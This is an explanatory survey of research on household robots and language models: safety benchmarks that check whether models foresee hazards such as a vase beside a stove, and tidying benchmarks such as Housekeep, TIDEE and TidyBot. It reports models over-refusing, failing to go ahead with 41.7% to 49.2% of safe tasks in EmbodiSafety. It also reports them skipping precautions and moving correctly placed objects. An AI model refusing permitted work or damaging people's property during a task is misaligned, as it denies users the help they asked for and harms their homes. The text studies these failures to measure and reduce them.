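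The models were much better at meeting conditions that applied after a risky step than those that applied before one. With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the later conditions and 16.7% of the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out the later duties from the record of its own actions. If it has turned on a stove, it should turn it off again in any kitchen. But not every kitchen has a bottle of oil beside the burner, so the model has to notice the bottle before its general knowledge is useful.

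Later models did not do clearly better. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, reran the benchmark with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.2 completed 78.0% of the tasks but only 28.0% safely, and Gemini 88.0% but only 25.8% safely. GPT-4o completed 35.3% safely in the same set of tests. When the researchers added safety tips and told the models to reason about risks at every step, the two newer models completed 45.3% and 46.0% of tasks safely.

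### Seeing, foreseeing and acting

Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't notice an object. Lu and colleagues found that drawing boxes around the objects in the images raised the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could name in advance from 47.8% to 65.7%. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect unsafe actions in the home, separates overlooked objects from failures to reason about consequences. In the least severe cases, the rate of overlooked objects was 48.0% for GPT-5.1 and 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Potentially fatal hazards were easier to see, but Qwen3's rate of reasoning failures rose to 17.2%. A vase near the edge of a shelf is probably more like the least severe cases, where the first difficulty is noticing the object.

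Better information about the room solves only part of the problem. Sima and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a structured record of the objects in the room and their states. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 18.4% to 28.0%, but the share of precautions it took rose only from 17.2% to 19.2%. The model was given the relevant facts but still did not predict how its next action would affect the objects.

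Sima and colleagues argue that many hazards exist only in combination with a plan. A fragile object on a countertop is safe until the robot decides to wipe the counter. Their system therefore makes the model state each action before taking it, and checks that action and the state of the room against a set of rules. If a rule applies, the system tells the model how to deal with the hazard. With this help, Qwen3-VL-8B took 46.8% of the precautions, and GPT-4o's share rose from 15.4% to 70.9%.

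This is a more developed version of Wang's caution step. Wang's program looked up what would happen on the next square, whereas this system has to recognise a dangerous combination of circumstances. It still relies on rules derived from a list of general safety principles, so it can apply a rule about fragile objects to a vase that nobody mentioned, but it has no rule for a kind of damage that the list leaves out. Some of the improvement therefore comes from naming the hazards in advance, in more general terms.

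A model may also recognise a hazard and do nothing about it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in the same kitchens in two roles. A model acting as a safety judge had to say whether it saw a hazard, and a model acting as the robot had to remove the hazard before continuing with its task. Given a written description of the scene as well as the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards and dealt with 60.1%, on average across hazard categories. The gap was wider for threats to property, such as a phone in a sink the robot is about to use. Gemini recognised 85.7% of these and dealt with 35.7%, and without the written description those figures fell to 21.4% and 7.1%. The researchers ran Gemini on only 100 examples, but Qwen 3 VL 32B, which they ran on the full set, had an even wider gap for threats to property, recognising 60.4% and dealing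 with 1.9% when given the description.

The most recent models are considerably better at recognising hazards that nobody has named. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave models computer-generated scenes from homes, workplaces and public places, each with an instruction for a robot. The model had to decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions, then explain the risk and propose an action. Some of the instructions were harmful, so the test also measures refusal. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response 72.6% of the time. It got both the response and the risk right 69.6% of the time, so when it chose the right response, it nearly always identified the risk correctly too. It got the response, risk and proposed action all right 56.1% of the time, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 55.8%.

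The two models rarely overlooked the need for caution. Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead without it in 4.6% of the cases that required it, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. But they also failed to go ahead with many safe tasks, 49.2% for Claude and 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The format may explain some of this, because the model has to consider refusing, asking and taking precautions every time, much as it has to list the risks first under one IS-Bench prompt. The results are good evidence that current models can foresee a hazard when asked to look for one, but much weaker evidence that they would stop to look for one during a household chore.

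Tests of this kind also depend on people or language models deciding beforehand which hazards to include. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, propose measuring the damage directly. In their 32 simulated household tasks, every object starts with a health of 100, and loses some whenever the force on it exceeds a threshold:

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The load is calculated from the forces acting on the object, and Λ determines how quickly damage builds up. Fragile objects have a low threshold and a high Λ. Similar formulas cover heat and liquids. Knocking over a vase will therefore reduce health points even if nobody listed "breaking a vase" as an event. But the measure covers only physical damage, so shuffling a stack of sorted papers doesn't reduce the health of any sheet.

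## Housekeep: finding what is out of place without instructions

A robot can also make a home worse without damaging anything, by moving things that were already where they belonged. *Housekeep*, a benchmark by Yash Kant and colleagues, tests whether a robot can tell these things from the ones that need tidying. A simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar house containing seven to ten loose objects. Three to five are misplaced, such as a lunch box on the floor of a child's room, and the rest are already in suitable places. Nobody tells the robot which is which. It has to explore, decide which objects are out of place and carry each of those to a better receptacle, meaning a surface or container.

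### Where people say things belong

Kant and colleagues defined the right places by surveying 372 people. The data cover 1,799 objects in 268 categories, with 585 placements in 105 rooms. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's receptacles into three groups. "Correct" meant that the object would be there after tidying, "misplaced" that it might be there in an untidy house, and "implausible" that it would hardly ever be there. In the researchers' example, the counter is a correct place for the salt shaker, the kitchen table is a misplaced one, and the sink is implausible.

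Ten people judged each pairing of an object category with a room type. A receptacle counted as correct if more than half of them said it was, so an object could have several correct places. *RoboTidy* (2025), a later benchmark, also accepts several containers for an object, ranked by priority.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. If 40% of pairs would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means that 64% agreed. People agreed most about sports equipment, tools and stationery, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food. These figures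 somewhat overstate agreement, because Kant and colleagues calculated them from the eight most similar answers out of each ten.

Housekeep also tested a robot with perfect knowledge of the survey and the house. It put every misplaced object in a correct receptacle, but on average only 65% of the annotators had called that receptacle correct. So even a robot that followed the majority perfectly would often put things where about a third of people wouldn't.

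The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest decisions. Every object starts either where most annotators thought it was correctly placed or where most thought it was misplaced, so the robot never has to judge a starting position that people disagree about. Annotators were also told to assume that plates were clean, fruit was fresh and packages were unopened, so their answers don't cover what a robot should do with a dirty cup. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* points out that tidying benchmarks largely assume that every object belongs in the home.

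### From scores to a plan

Kant and colleagues built a baseline robot around RoBERTa, the language model that rated actions in the text adventure games. The program uses RoBERTa to convert the names of objects, rooms and receptacles into lists of numbers. A small neural network, trained on part of the survey, then adjusts the numbers so that an object's list is close to the lists for the places where people keep it. The program scores each pairing of an object and a place by how close their lists are.

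One network scores rooms and another scores the receptacles within a room. The program combines them:

P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

For a fork, the first factor should be higher for the kitchen than for the bathroom, and the second should be higher for a cabinet than for the top of the oven.

The program flags an object as misplaced if the second score for the receptacle it is on now is below a threshold. For each flagged object, the program ranks the rooms, then ranks the suitable receptacles in each room, and chooses the best one the robot has found so far. The robot makes any moves on its list in the order it discovered the objects. When the list is empty, the robot explores for another 16 steps and the program recalculates the scores.

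Most of the knowledge in this system came from the survey. The researchers also tested RoBERTa without survey training by having it fill in the blank in sentences such as "in the kitchen, usually you put the fork in ...". They scored how near the top of the ranking the correct places came, with 1 as a perfect score. When ranking receptacles for new kinds of objects, RoBERTa scored 0.42, slightly worse than a random ranking at 0.46. With survey training it scored 0.81, the same as for the objects it had trained on. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, scored 0.76 after the same training. RoBERTa's knowledge from text helped extend the survey to objects missing from the training data, but its advantage over GloVe was modest.

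The program was less successful with rooms. Its score was perfect for familiar objects but only 0.65 for new ones, compared with 0.59 for a random ranking. For a banana, it ranked the kitchen first, then the garage, the utility room and the closet, with the dining room fifth.

### Judgement and exploration

To find out where the robot went wrong, Kant and colleagues replaced parts of it with perfect versions. Perfect judgement meant using the survey answers directly, and perfect exploration meant knowing the location of everything in the house. The table gives the percentage of objects that ended up in a correct place, out of all those that were misplaced at the start or that the robot picked up.

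| Judgement | Exploration | Familiar kinds of objects (%) | New kinds of objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect | Robot's own | 64 | 65 |
| Language model | Perfect | 44 | 32 |
| Language model | Robot's own | 30 | 23 |

Judgement was a larger problem than exploration. Even with perfect exploration, the language model got fewer than half of the objects right, and it did worse with unfamiliar ones. Exploration errors were about equally common for familiar and unfamiliar objects, as one would expect, since both are equally easy to come across. The robot tidied a whole house correctly in only about 1% of episodes. With perfect exploration, the rate for familiar objects was still only 4%, because the robot usually had to make about four correct moves in a row and 0.44⁴ is about 0.04.

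Almost none of the errors in these figures come from perception, because the simulator gave the robot each object's identity, the receptacle it was on and the room that receptacle was in. A real robot would have to work these out from its camera images.

Later planners improved on these results. *LLM-Personalize* (2024) reports an increase of over 30 percent in success over earlier language-model planners, scored against the *Housekeep* preference data. But the original system is still a clear example of a robot that relies on a shared norm, because its scores depend only on the names of the object, the room and the receptacle. A mug on a desk gets the same score in every house, and the robot puts a twelfth mug in the same place whether or not one cupboard already holds the other eleven.

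### Things that were already in place

In a task like this, the robot leaves an object alone only because it has not flagged it as misplaced. If the robot misses a misplaced object, the room stays untidy but gets no worse, whereas a false alarm makes the robot disturb an object that was already in the right place.

Kant and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, though in a home they may not be. If disturbing a correctly placed object does nine times as much harm as tidying a misplaced one does good, the robot should move an object only when it is more than 90% sure that the object is misplaced. A lower threshold would have made the baseline more cautious but would also have left more mess.

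The main success measure can also reward unnecessary moves. Suppose four objects are misplaced and the robot fixes two, for a score of 50%. If it also moves two correctly placed mugs somewhere wrong, the score falls to two out of six, or 33%. But if it moves them to another acceptable shelf, the score rises to four out of six, or 67%, even though a resident who can no longer find the mugs might not consider this an improvement.

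Kant and colleagues describe such false alarms but do not count them. In some episodes, the robot rearranged several objects before it had found any misplaced ones, so everything it had moved by then had already been in a correct place. In about a quarter of the episodes plotted for one eight-room house, it made the opposite mistake and explored until the end without moving anything, even though it had come across all the misplaced objects.

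Housekeep's efficiency measure gives a rough upper limit on the share of handled objects that were already in place. It is formally defined as an average over everything the robot handled, where an object scores zero if it did not need moving and at most one if it did. With perfect exploration, the average was 0.57 for familiar objects and 0.42 for new ones, so on average at most 43% of the familiar objects handled and 58% of the new ones were already in place. The true shares could be much lower, because objects taken to the wrong place also score zero.

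Li, Yu and colleagues provide better evidence in *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024). They scattered objects at random in eight simulated homes and used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to rate each object's position from 0 to 100. The program flagged every object rated 50 or below. The prompt defined 50 as difficult to judge, so the robot would move an object when GPT-4V was unsure about its position.

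GPT-4V flagged 88.0% of the misplaced objects, and 90.8% of the objects it flagged were misplaced. On the same test, the *Housekeep* ranker flagged 70.7% of the misplaced objects, and 83.1% of its flags were correct. That 83.1% is less impressive than it looks, since random guessing reached 81.5% because most of the scattered objects were misplaced.

These figures and GPT-4V's overall accuracy of 82.9% determine its false alarm rate. Out of every 1,000 objects, about 818 must have been misplaced and 182 correctly placed. GPT-4V flagged about 720 of the misplaced objects and 73 of the correctly placed ones, which is 40% of the objects it should have left alone. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of roughly two thirds for the *Housekeep* ranker.

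A real home usually has a much smaller share of misplaced objects than this test. If 10 objects out of 100 were misplaced and GPT-4V made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90. Four out of five moves would then disturb a correctly placed object. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a lived-in home, because the correctly placed objects in the test had landed there by chance, perhaps next to unrelated things, and residents' own arrangements may be easier to recognise. GPT-4V is also an old model now. But a test in which most objects are misplaced will make any tidying robot look more careful than it would be in a real home.

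Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4V descriptions of how people seemed to use each piece of furniture, inferred from what was on and around it. For example, a table against the wall by the entrance might be for keys and shoes. With these descriptions, GPT-4V flagged 88.0% of misplaced objects, up from 81.3%, but by the same calculation its false alarm rate stayed at about 40%.

### Learning from tidy rooms

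*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) took its standard of tidiness from the kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms furnished by the designers of the AI2-THOR simulator, instead of from a survey. The researchers treated each object's original position as "in place". They then dropped or threw objects around each room, labelled the moved objects "out of place", and trained detectors to tell the two apart.

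The researchers tested three detectors on finding out-of-place objects in a picture and labelling them correctly. One used images, one used language, and the third combined both. The language detector used BERT, a language model, to judge written descriptions such as "The pillow is next to the laptop. The pillow is supported by the side table." On a scale from 0 to 100, the image detector scored 37.2, the language detector 16.7 and the combined one 38.9.

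When the simulator supplied the exact identity and position of every object, a language detector scored 85.2, so most of the original difficulty came from inaccurate descriptions. In these rooms, a few simple relations between objects were nearly enough to identify what was out of place. The images helped mainly by showing what was where, rather than by adding knowledge about tidiness that words lack.

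Images can still capture distinctions that an object's name leaves out. Sarch and colleagues note that tall lamps often stand on the floor and short ones on a bedside table, but the word "lamp" covers both. To test how much such details matter, they compared TIDEE with a version that always chose the most common receptacle for each kind of object. People preferred TIDEE's placement 54.3% of the time, so the gain from looking at the particular object and room was small. People preferred TIDEE's placement to the mess in 92% of comparisons, but to the original position in only 34%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

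A detector trained this way also learns the habits of whoever designed the rooms. Sarch and colleagues showed that words could correct it. The language detector first gave alarm clocks on desks about a 10% chance of being out of place, which rose to about 70% after further training with examples that labelled this arrangement as wrong. Before this training, it gave a book on a desk a 63% chance of being out of place and a pillow on a bed 56%. General knowledge from text would probably have prevented both mistakes.

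A robot may disturb things even when it has no need to guess what people want. In another test, the robot first saw the tidy room, then had to restore it after someone had shuffled the objects. An earlier method left 10% more objects misplaced than it had started with. TIDEE reduced the number by only 6%, and when the researchers added realistic errors to its estimate of its own movements, it left the room slightly worse than it found it. The robot had already seen the correct arrangement, so these failures came from perception, memory and movement.

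### Which part of an arrangement a shared norm can explain

TIDEE and the *Housekeep* baseline both learned where things usually go. In their 63-person study, Fashae and colleagues also measured four reasons people have for putting an object somewhere:

- Spatial practicality: the object fits the layout of the room.
- Habitual convenience: things people use often are easy to reach.
- Semantic coherence: things that people use together are kept together.
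- Commonsense appropriateness: the object is where most people would expect it.

Each participant arranged a kitchen and a living room, once from scratch and once starting from an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and answered 12 questions about their reasons, three for each kind of reason. Fashae and colleagues then tested whether people who gave more weight to a reason were also more satisfied with the result. An increase of one standard deviation in the weight given to either spatial practicality or semantic coherence roughly tripled the odds of higher satisfaction, while the same increase for habitual convenience raised the odds by a factor of 1.9.

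For common sense, the factor was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.9, so it may have made no difference. But this doesn't show that common sense was unimportant. Its interval overlaps with those for the other reasons, and it tends to occur alongside them. For example, someone who keeps milk in the fridge is following both a shared norm and the layout of the kitchen. If common sense mainly rules out bad places, as the researchers suggest, its effect would also be hard to detect among people who all avoided those places.

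A language model can supply common expectations and much of the knowledge about which things people use together, but not the layout of a particular room or the habits of its residents.

Fashae and colleagues also built a planner that scored arrangements on all four reasons, weighted by a participant's answers, with GPT-4 supplying the common-sense scores. In a test with four participants, it chose the same receptacle as the person for 40% to 90% of the objects. In both living rooms, it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl, while the participants had put theirs on the sofa. The planner added the four scores, so the others could outweigh a low score for common sense. If people use common sense as a filter, a planner should probably use it to exclude such places before weighing the other reasons.

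One of the two kitchen participants kept apples in the fridge, and the other kept them in a bowl on the kitchen island. Both places are sensible, so a filter would not have determined where the apples go. A robot would need evidence about the person to choose between the two places.

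## TidyBot: from a few examples to one person's rules

To get that evidence, a robot can ask the person where a few things go and work out the rest from the answers. Wu and colleagues built TidyBot, a wheeled robot with one arm, to do this with objects on the floor. They argue that no single plan can suit every home, because taste and culture affect even where people keep their shirts. A robot that averages many people's answers, as the *Housekeep* baseline did, would put everyone's shirts in the same kind of place. So would the language-model planners of the time, which produced the same plan for a task no matter who set it.

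Earlier ways of personalising took a lot of work. Either the user named a place for every object, or a program predicted the user's choices from those of people with similar habits, which required collecting many other people's preferences. TidyBot uses a few example placements from one person and an ordinary language model with no extra training.

### From placements to a rule

Before the robot starts, the user types the example placements. A program rewrites them as lines of code that list the objects and receptacles and then move each object to its place. The last line is an unfinished comment that begins with "Summary", and the language model completes it. Wu and colleagues chose code because language models have trained on a lot of it and because another program can easily read the answer.

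In the paper's main example, the user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarises this as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. The program prompts the model again with this summary, the two receptacles and four new objects. The model assigns the black socks and navy socks to the closet, and the white shirt and beige shirt to the drawer.

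The second prompt doesn't include the original placements, so the model can't recover anything the summary leaves out. TidyBot uses the same method to learn whether to set an object down gently or toss it into its receptacle. In the paper's own example, the user wants the dark purple shirt tossed and the other two shirts set down, but the summary omits this exception and gives only a general rule to place shirts and toss socks. The omission hardly matters for a shirt, but if a user's examples were mostly plastic bottles, the same kind of summary could lead the robot to toss a glass one.

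### Accuracy on new objects

Wu and colleagues tested the choice of receptacle with written descriptions, without the robot. They created 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five receptacles. For every receptacle, the model received two example placements and had to place two new objects. Most scenarios sorted things by general category, such as clothes and toys. Some also used an attribute, such as plastic or metal, or a function, such as winter or summer wear.

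The table shows the results. The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

| Basis for placing new objects | Correct receptacle (%) |
|---|---|
| Common sense, no examples | 45.6 |
| Most similar example, by WordNet | 67.5 |
| Most similar example, by RoBERTa | 77.8 |
| Examples, no summary | 78.5 |
| Most similar example, by CLIP | 83.7 |
| Language model's summary of the examples | 91.2 |
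| Human-written summary of the examples | 97.5 |

Three of these methods put each new object wherever the most similar example had gone. One measured similarity with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that organises words by meaning. Another used CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, though here it compared only object names. Such methods struggle when a person sorts by something other than the kind of object. WordNet's accuracy fell to 59.8% in scenarios that sorted objects by an attribute, and CLIP could put dress trousers with sweatpants when the user had separated formal clothes from casual ones.

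Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people which placements better matched the examples. The participants preferred those from the summary in 46.9% of comparisons and those from CLIP in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. They were judging how well each method followed someone else's examples, so the study doesn't show how satisfied they would have been in their own homes.

The model did considerably worse when it didn't summarise the examples first. In the clothes example, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet. This is a common way to store clothes, and it fits all four of the user's placements except the yellow shirt. Wu and colleagues found that placements made without a summary were generally sensible but could be inconsistent with the user's preferences. The model seems to have relied too much on its text prior and too little on the examples.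 Writing a summary first probably gives the examples more weight, because a good summary has to account for the yellow shirt too.

With human-written summaries, the model was right 97.5% of the time, so it could usually apply a good rule. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the summaries it wrote itself. Some only listed the example objects, which gave no guidance about new ones. Others combined the top and bottom drawers into "drawers", so the model couldn't determine which one to use. The summaries even caused errors with the example objects, which the model placed correctly only 91.8% of the time. A robot could avoid those errors by looking up the user's original answer.

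Li and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-4V, on this benchmark, giving it the examples as objects already in the room rather than as instructions. It placed 91.4% of new objects correctly, about the same as TidyBot's 90.7% when every object counted equally. Li and colleagues had criticised TidyBot because collecting examples for each scene is tedious. A robot might be able to use correctly placed objects already in a home as examples, though it would first need to tell them apart from things someone had left lying around.

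### Common sense without the examples

In the common-sense condition, the program gave the model only the new objects and the receptacles, with an instruction to put the objects where they belonged. The model was right 45.6% of the time, half as often as when it also had a summary of the user's examples. Wu and colleagues don't report how well random guessing would do, but their scenarios had 3.5 receptacles on average, which implies an accuracy between 29% and 35%. The model's common sense therefore improved on guessing by about 11 to 17 percentage points, and the user's examples added another 45.6.

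In the clothes example, the model put both pairs of socks in the drawer and both shirts in the closet. Most people would probably find this reasonable, but all four placements were wrong for this user.

One of the real-robot scenarios on Wu and colleagues' project page illustrates why the text prior falls short. The user's rules were:

- cans in the recycling bin
- clothes on the sofa
- wooden blocks in the drawer
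- snacks in the plastic storage box
- fruit in the black storage box

Almost anyone could guess the rule about cans, because it follows a shared norm. The rule about clothes goes against the usual norm, so without examples a model would probably choose the drawer. For the fruit and snacks, common sense gives little reason to prefer one box to the other. Another user kept fruit on the left shelf and tools on the right. A model can't learn such personal preferences from general text.

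A model with better general common sense is not necessarily better at learning a person's rules. Of the four models Wu and colleagues tested, PaLM 540B was the most accurate without examples, at 49.6%, but tied for last, at 75.7%, when it had to summarise examples and use the summary.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Wu and colleagues deliberately included varied preferences and counted only one receptacle as correct for each object. *RoboTidy* also tested models with two to five containers per scene, but accepted any container its annotators considered suitable. Under that standard, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL was right 92.7% of the time without examples and 94.6% with them. These figures are approximate, because another of the benchmark's tables gives 94.0% and 95.6% for what appears to be the same model. The scenes and models also differ from TidyBot's, but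 the contrast is large enough to suggest that common sense is a much better guide to an acceptable place than to the place a particular person uses.

Participants in Fashae and colleagues' study agreed little with one another, so the gap in TidyBot's results is probably not due only to the benchmark's design.

### How the text prior helps examples generalise

TidyBot still relies heavily on the text prior when it learns from examples, because the four clothes placements fit many rules. For instance, the user might keep black and purple shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer. This rule fits the examples just as well as sorting by light and dark, but it would put the navy socks in the drawer.

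The model probably chose light and dark because people often sort clothes that way, and its training text reflects this. It also had to know from that text that navy is dark and beige is light, since neither colour appeared in the examples. The examples showed where each group belonged. This is a more reliable use of common sense than asking the model to guess where an unknown person keeps their socks, because people's sorting rules are often familiar even when their choice of drawer is not.

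If the person's rule is unusual, the same prior can mislead the robot. Someone might keep their work clothes in the closet and happen to own mostly dark ones. The robot would then learn to sort by colour and put a white work shirt in the drawer. A few more examples could reveal the mistake, but only if they included a light-coloured work shirt or a dark casual one.

The categories also make it easier for the robot to recognise objects. After reaching an object, TidyBot takes a close-up picture, and CLIP compares it with the categories in the user's rules. The robot only has to recognise a pair of navy socks as dark clothing. On 222 images from the robot tests, CLIP was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among these categories, 70.7% when choosing among the names of the individual objects in the scenario, and 52.3% when choosing among the names of all the objects from every scenario.

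### Results on the robot

Wu and colleagues tested the complete robot in eight scenarios, with ten new objects in each and three runs per scenario. It put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the correct receptacle. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, CLIP identified the category of 95.5% of those, and the robot carried out the chosen movement for 96.2%. The product of these three rates is almost exactly 85%.

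Given the category CLIP had chosen, the language model always selected the right receptacle and way of handling the object. The failures came from finding, recognising and moving objects. But eight scenarios are too few to show that the summaries are this reliable in general, especially since the model made more mistakes on the 96 written scenarios. The researchers had also programmed in the receptacles' locations, so the robot did not have to find them.

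The categories leave out an object's condition, which sometimes matters more than its kind. A rule that cans go in the recycling bin works for empty cans, but it would also apply to an unopened one that had rolled out of a shopping bag. A person who gave two empty cans as examples might not think to mention that they were empty. General knowledge about cans could suggest this exception, but TidyBot would have to detect whether the can was full and check the rule against that knowledge before acting.

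### Clean rules and a cleared floor

The preferences in the benchmark follow consistent rules, which suits a method that looks for rules. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) compared two artificial users who follow consistent rules with five real people arranging a fridge, and found that the real people were less consistent from one set of objects to the next. This comparison is small, but they also found that a GPT-4 version of TidyBot placed only 44% of objects correctly on a larger collection of real people's arrangements.

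They also point out that TidyBot learns from a single example arrangement. A robot can't tell a settled habit from a one-time choice by seeing one arrangement. If a user put the cereal on the lower shelf because the upper one was full that day, the summary may turn this into a rule about breakfast food. Several arrangements would help distinguish the two, but they would also contradict each other, and TidyBot has no way to record that a person is happy with either shelf.

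TidyBot treats everything on the floor as something to put away. It goes to the nearest object, classifies it, moves it to a receptacle, and repeats until it finds nothing else on the floor. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* notes that TidyBot and similar methods predict where each object should go but do not decide whether to place it at all.

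This assumption is reasonable for socks and empty cans, because most people don't want them on the floor. It is less safe for a pair of shoes by the door or photographs someone has spread out to sort. The image classifier, CLIP, makes the problem worse because it always picks one of the categories it is given, even when none of them fits. If the user's only rules were about light and dark clothes, the robot would have to classify a letter on the floor as one or the other, and a white letter would probably end up in the drawer with the yellow shirt.

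The user could include examples of things to leave alone, and the model could summarise those too. But the user would have to remember to mention those things, and someone listing where clothes and toys go may not think of the photographs until the robot has picked them up.

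## Tidying a desk without taking apart the Lego car

In the same year as TidyBot, Kwon and colleagues built a robot that could choose to leave an object exactly as it was. Their example is a desk with a carefully built Lego sports car on it. Someone asked to clean the desk would leave the car whole, even though boxing up the bricks would clear more space. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Social Reasoning*, the first version of the paper, add that Lego sports cars are uncommon, so it would be hard to plan for one.

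What the robot should do with the car depends on details that its name doesn't include. A car that a toddler made from a few large blocks can go in the toy box, but a model with over 1,000 pieces is probably on display. A vision-language model of the time might describe the car without mentioning that it was made of Lego. Even a perfect vision-language model would fail if a bag hid the car in the picture. Kwon and colleagues give other examples on their project page, including a sheet of paper that needs a close-up and a camera behind a box.

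The robot therefore has to move its camera to get the information it lacks, which roboticists call active perception. It uses close-ups to find out what condition an object is in, whereas TidyBot took a close-up of each object only to find out what kind of object it was.

### From a list of names to an action

GPT-4 does the reasoning in this system, and InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, answers questions about the photographs. The process starts with a list of the objects on the surface, such as a sports car and a cup. The researchers supplied the correct names themselves, so that GPT-4 would not generate questions about objects that weren't there.

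The program then prompts GPT-4 to reason about how to tidy each object appropriately before writing a yes-or-no question about it. For the car, GPT-4 might reason that a toy should be put away but a model someone has built should stay on display, and so write the question "Is the car made of Lego?" The reasoning comes first because a question is useful only if its answer could change what the robot does. "Does the cup have a logo?" is easy to answer but not useful, because the cup needs the same treatment either way.

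The prompt allows only questions that a photograph can answer, and it explicitly rules out asking whether someone is using the object. A photograph can still show some signs of use. In the prompt's worked example, a charging cable should stay in place if it is connected to a device that needs charging, and the connection is visible.

Next, GPT-4 chooses whether to take the close-up from the front, back, left, right or top. It has no image of the object, so it relies on general knowledge, for instance that the contents of an opaque mug are visible only from above. For the car, it chooses the front. The robot takes the picture, InstructBLIP answers yes, no or unknown, and the program adds the answer to its notes on the car. The program can repeat these steps to gather more details.

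Finally, GPT-4 uses the notes to answer a multiple-choice question about what to do. For one cup, the options were:

- clean and empty: leave it as it is
- holding a drink: put it on a coaster
- empty with dried residue inside: wash and dry it
- full of pens and office supplies: organise the supplies
- chipped or cracked: throw it away

If the notes record that the cup is empty but stained, GPT-4 should choose to wash it. The photograph from above would be enough to tell most of these conditions apart, but one from the side might not show that the cup has no pens in it or that it is stained.

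The options for the sports car are to leave it as it is, put a fallen model back on its stand, tidy up a remote-controlled car with its controller and cable, leave a collectible car in its packaging, or reattach loose parts. None of them involves taking the car apart, so GPT-4 could choose the right action but could not make the mistake that motivates the paper. The physical robot had no command for dismantling things either. It could only leave an object alone, move it or discard it, so the most harm it could deliberately do to the car was to put it in a bin.

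### What the benchmark measures

To test the system on more objects, Kwon and colleagues created MessySurfaces, a set of photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, 45 of them office desks. The 51 people who supplied the pictures took a wide view of each surface and five close-ups of each object from different angles. In this test, the system "moves the camera" by choosing one of the five close-ups.

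On average, 68% of the objects were occluded in the wide view. The researchers calculated this figure from how often annotators said they could not answer a question about an object from the wide view, so it includes objects that were too small or too far away to judge, as well as those behind something else.

A language model wrote the multiple-choice options by listing five conditions each object might be in and then an action for each condition, including one that left the object as it was. Five annotators looked at all the photographs and chose the option that fitted best, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. Where two options tied, both counted as correct. The researchers dropped 16 of the original 324 questions because most annotators thought none of the options fitted.

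Each option pairs a condition with an action, so much of the common sense is already in the question. Once GPT-4 has the information that the cup is full of pens, it doesn't have to work out what people do with such a cup. The benchmark score therefore mainly reflects whether the system discovered the object's condition. A separate rating gives better evidence about the text prior. Annotators judged how appropriate each action was for its condition, and the average was 4.1 out of 5. This suggests that the language model captured the shared norms for ordinary objects well, at least by the standards of the annotators, who were English speakers in the United States and Britain.

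### How much the questions and close-ups helped

After five rounds of questions, the full system was 27.7 percentage points more accurate than a version that had only the objects' names. This figure averages two tests, one in which InstructBLIP answered the questions and one in which a person did. The difference was statistically significant. An object's name was a poor guide to what the robot should do with it, even for a language model that had learned the norms.

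The comparisons that isolate the system's two main ideas gave weaker results. Questions chosen for their relevance to tidying beat ordinary factual questions by about 5 points, and asking about close-ups beat asking the same kind of questions about the wide view by about 6. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. Asking questions about the wide view alone produced about 22 of the 27.7 points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 12.9%, which is the mean of these two differences and the 27.7-point gain, and comes mostly from the latter.

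This is surprising, because close-ups made many more questions answerable. People judged 32% of the questions answerable from the wide view, compared with 67% from the close-up angles GPT-4 chose. Getting closer mattered much more than choosing the right angle, since 59% were answerable from the angles GPT-4 hadn't chosen, and always using the front view would have made 63% answerable.

The better pictures helped InstructBLIP only a little. The version the researchers used for the main test answered correctly 52.0% of the time with the wide view and 56.3% with the angle GPT-4 chose. Guessing evenly among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the photographs, especially the close-ups, were unlike those in the model's training data.

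But InstructBLIP can't fully explain the small average gains, since they were also small when a person answered the questions. Some of the extra details probably didn't change which action was best. Annotators also found the questions less useful and relevant in later rounds. Kwon and colleagues suggest there is little more to ask about something as simple as a keyboard without touching it or talking to people in the room.

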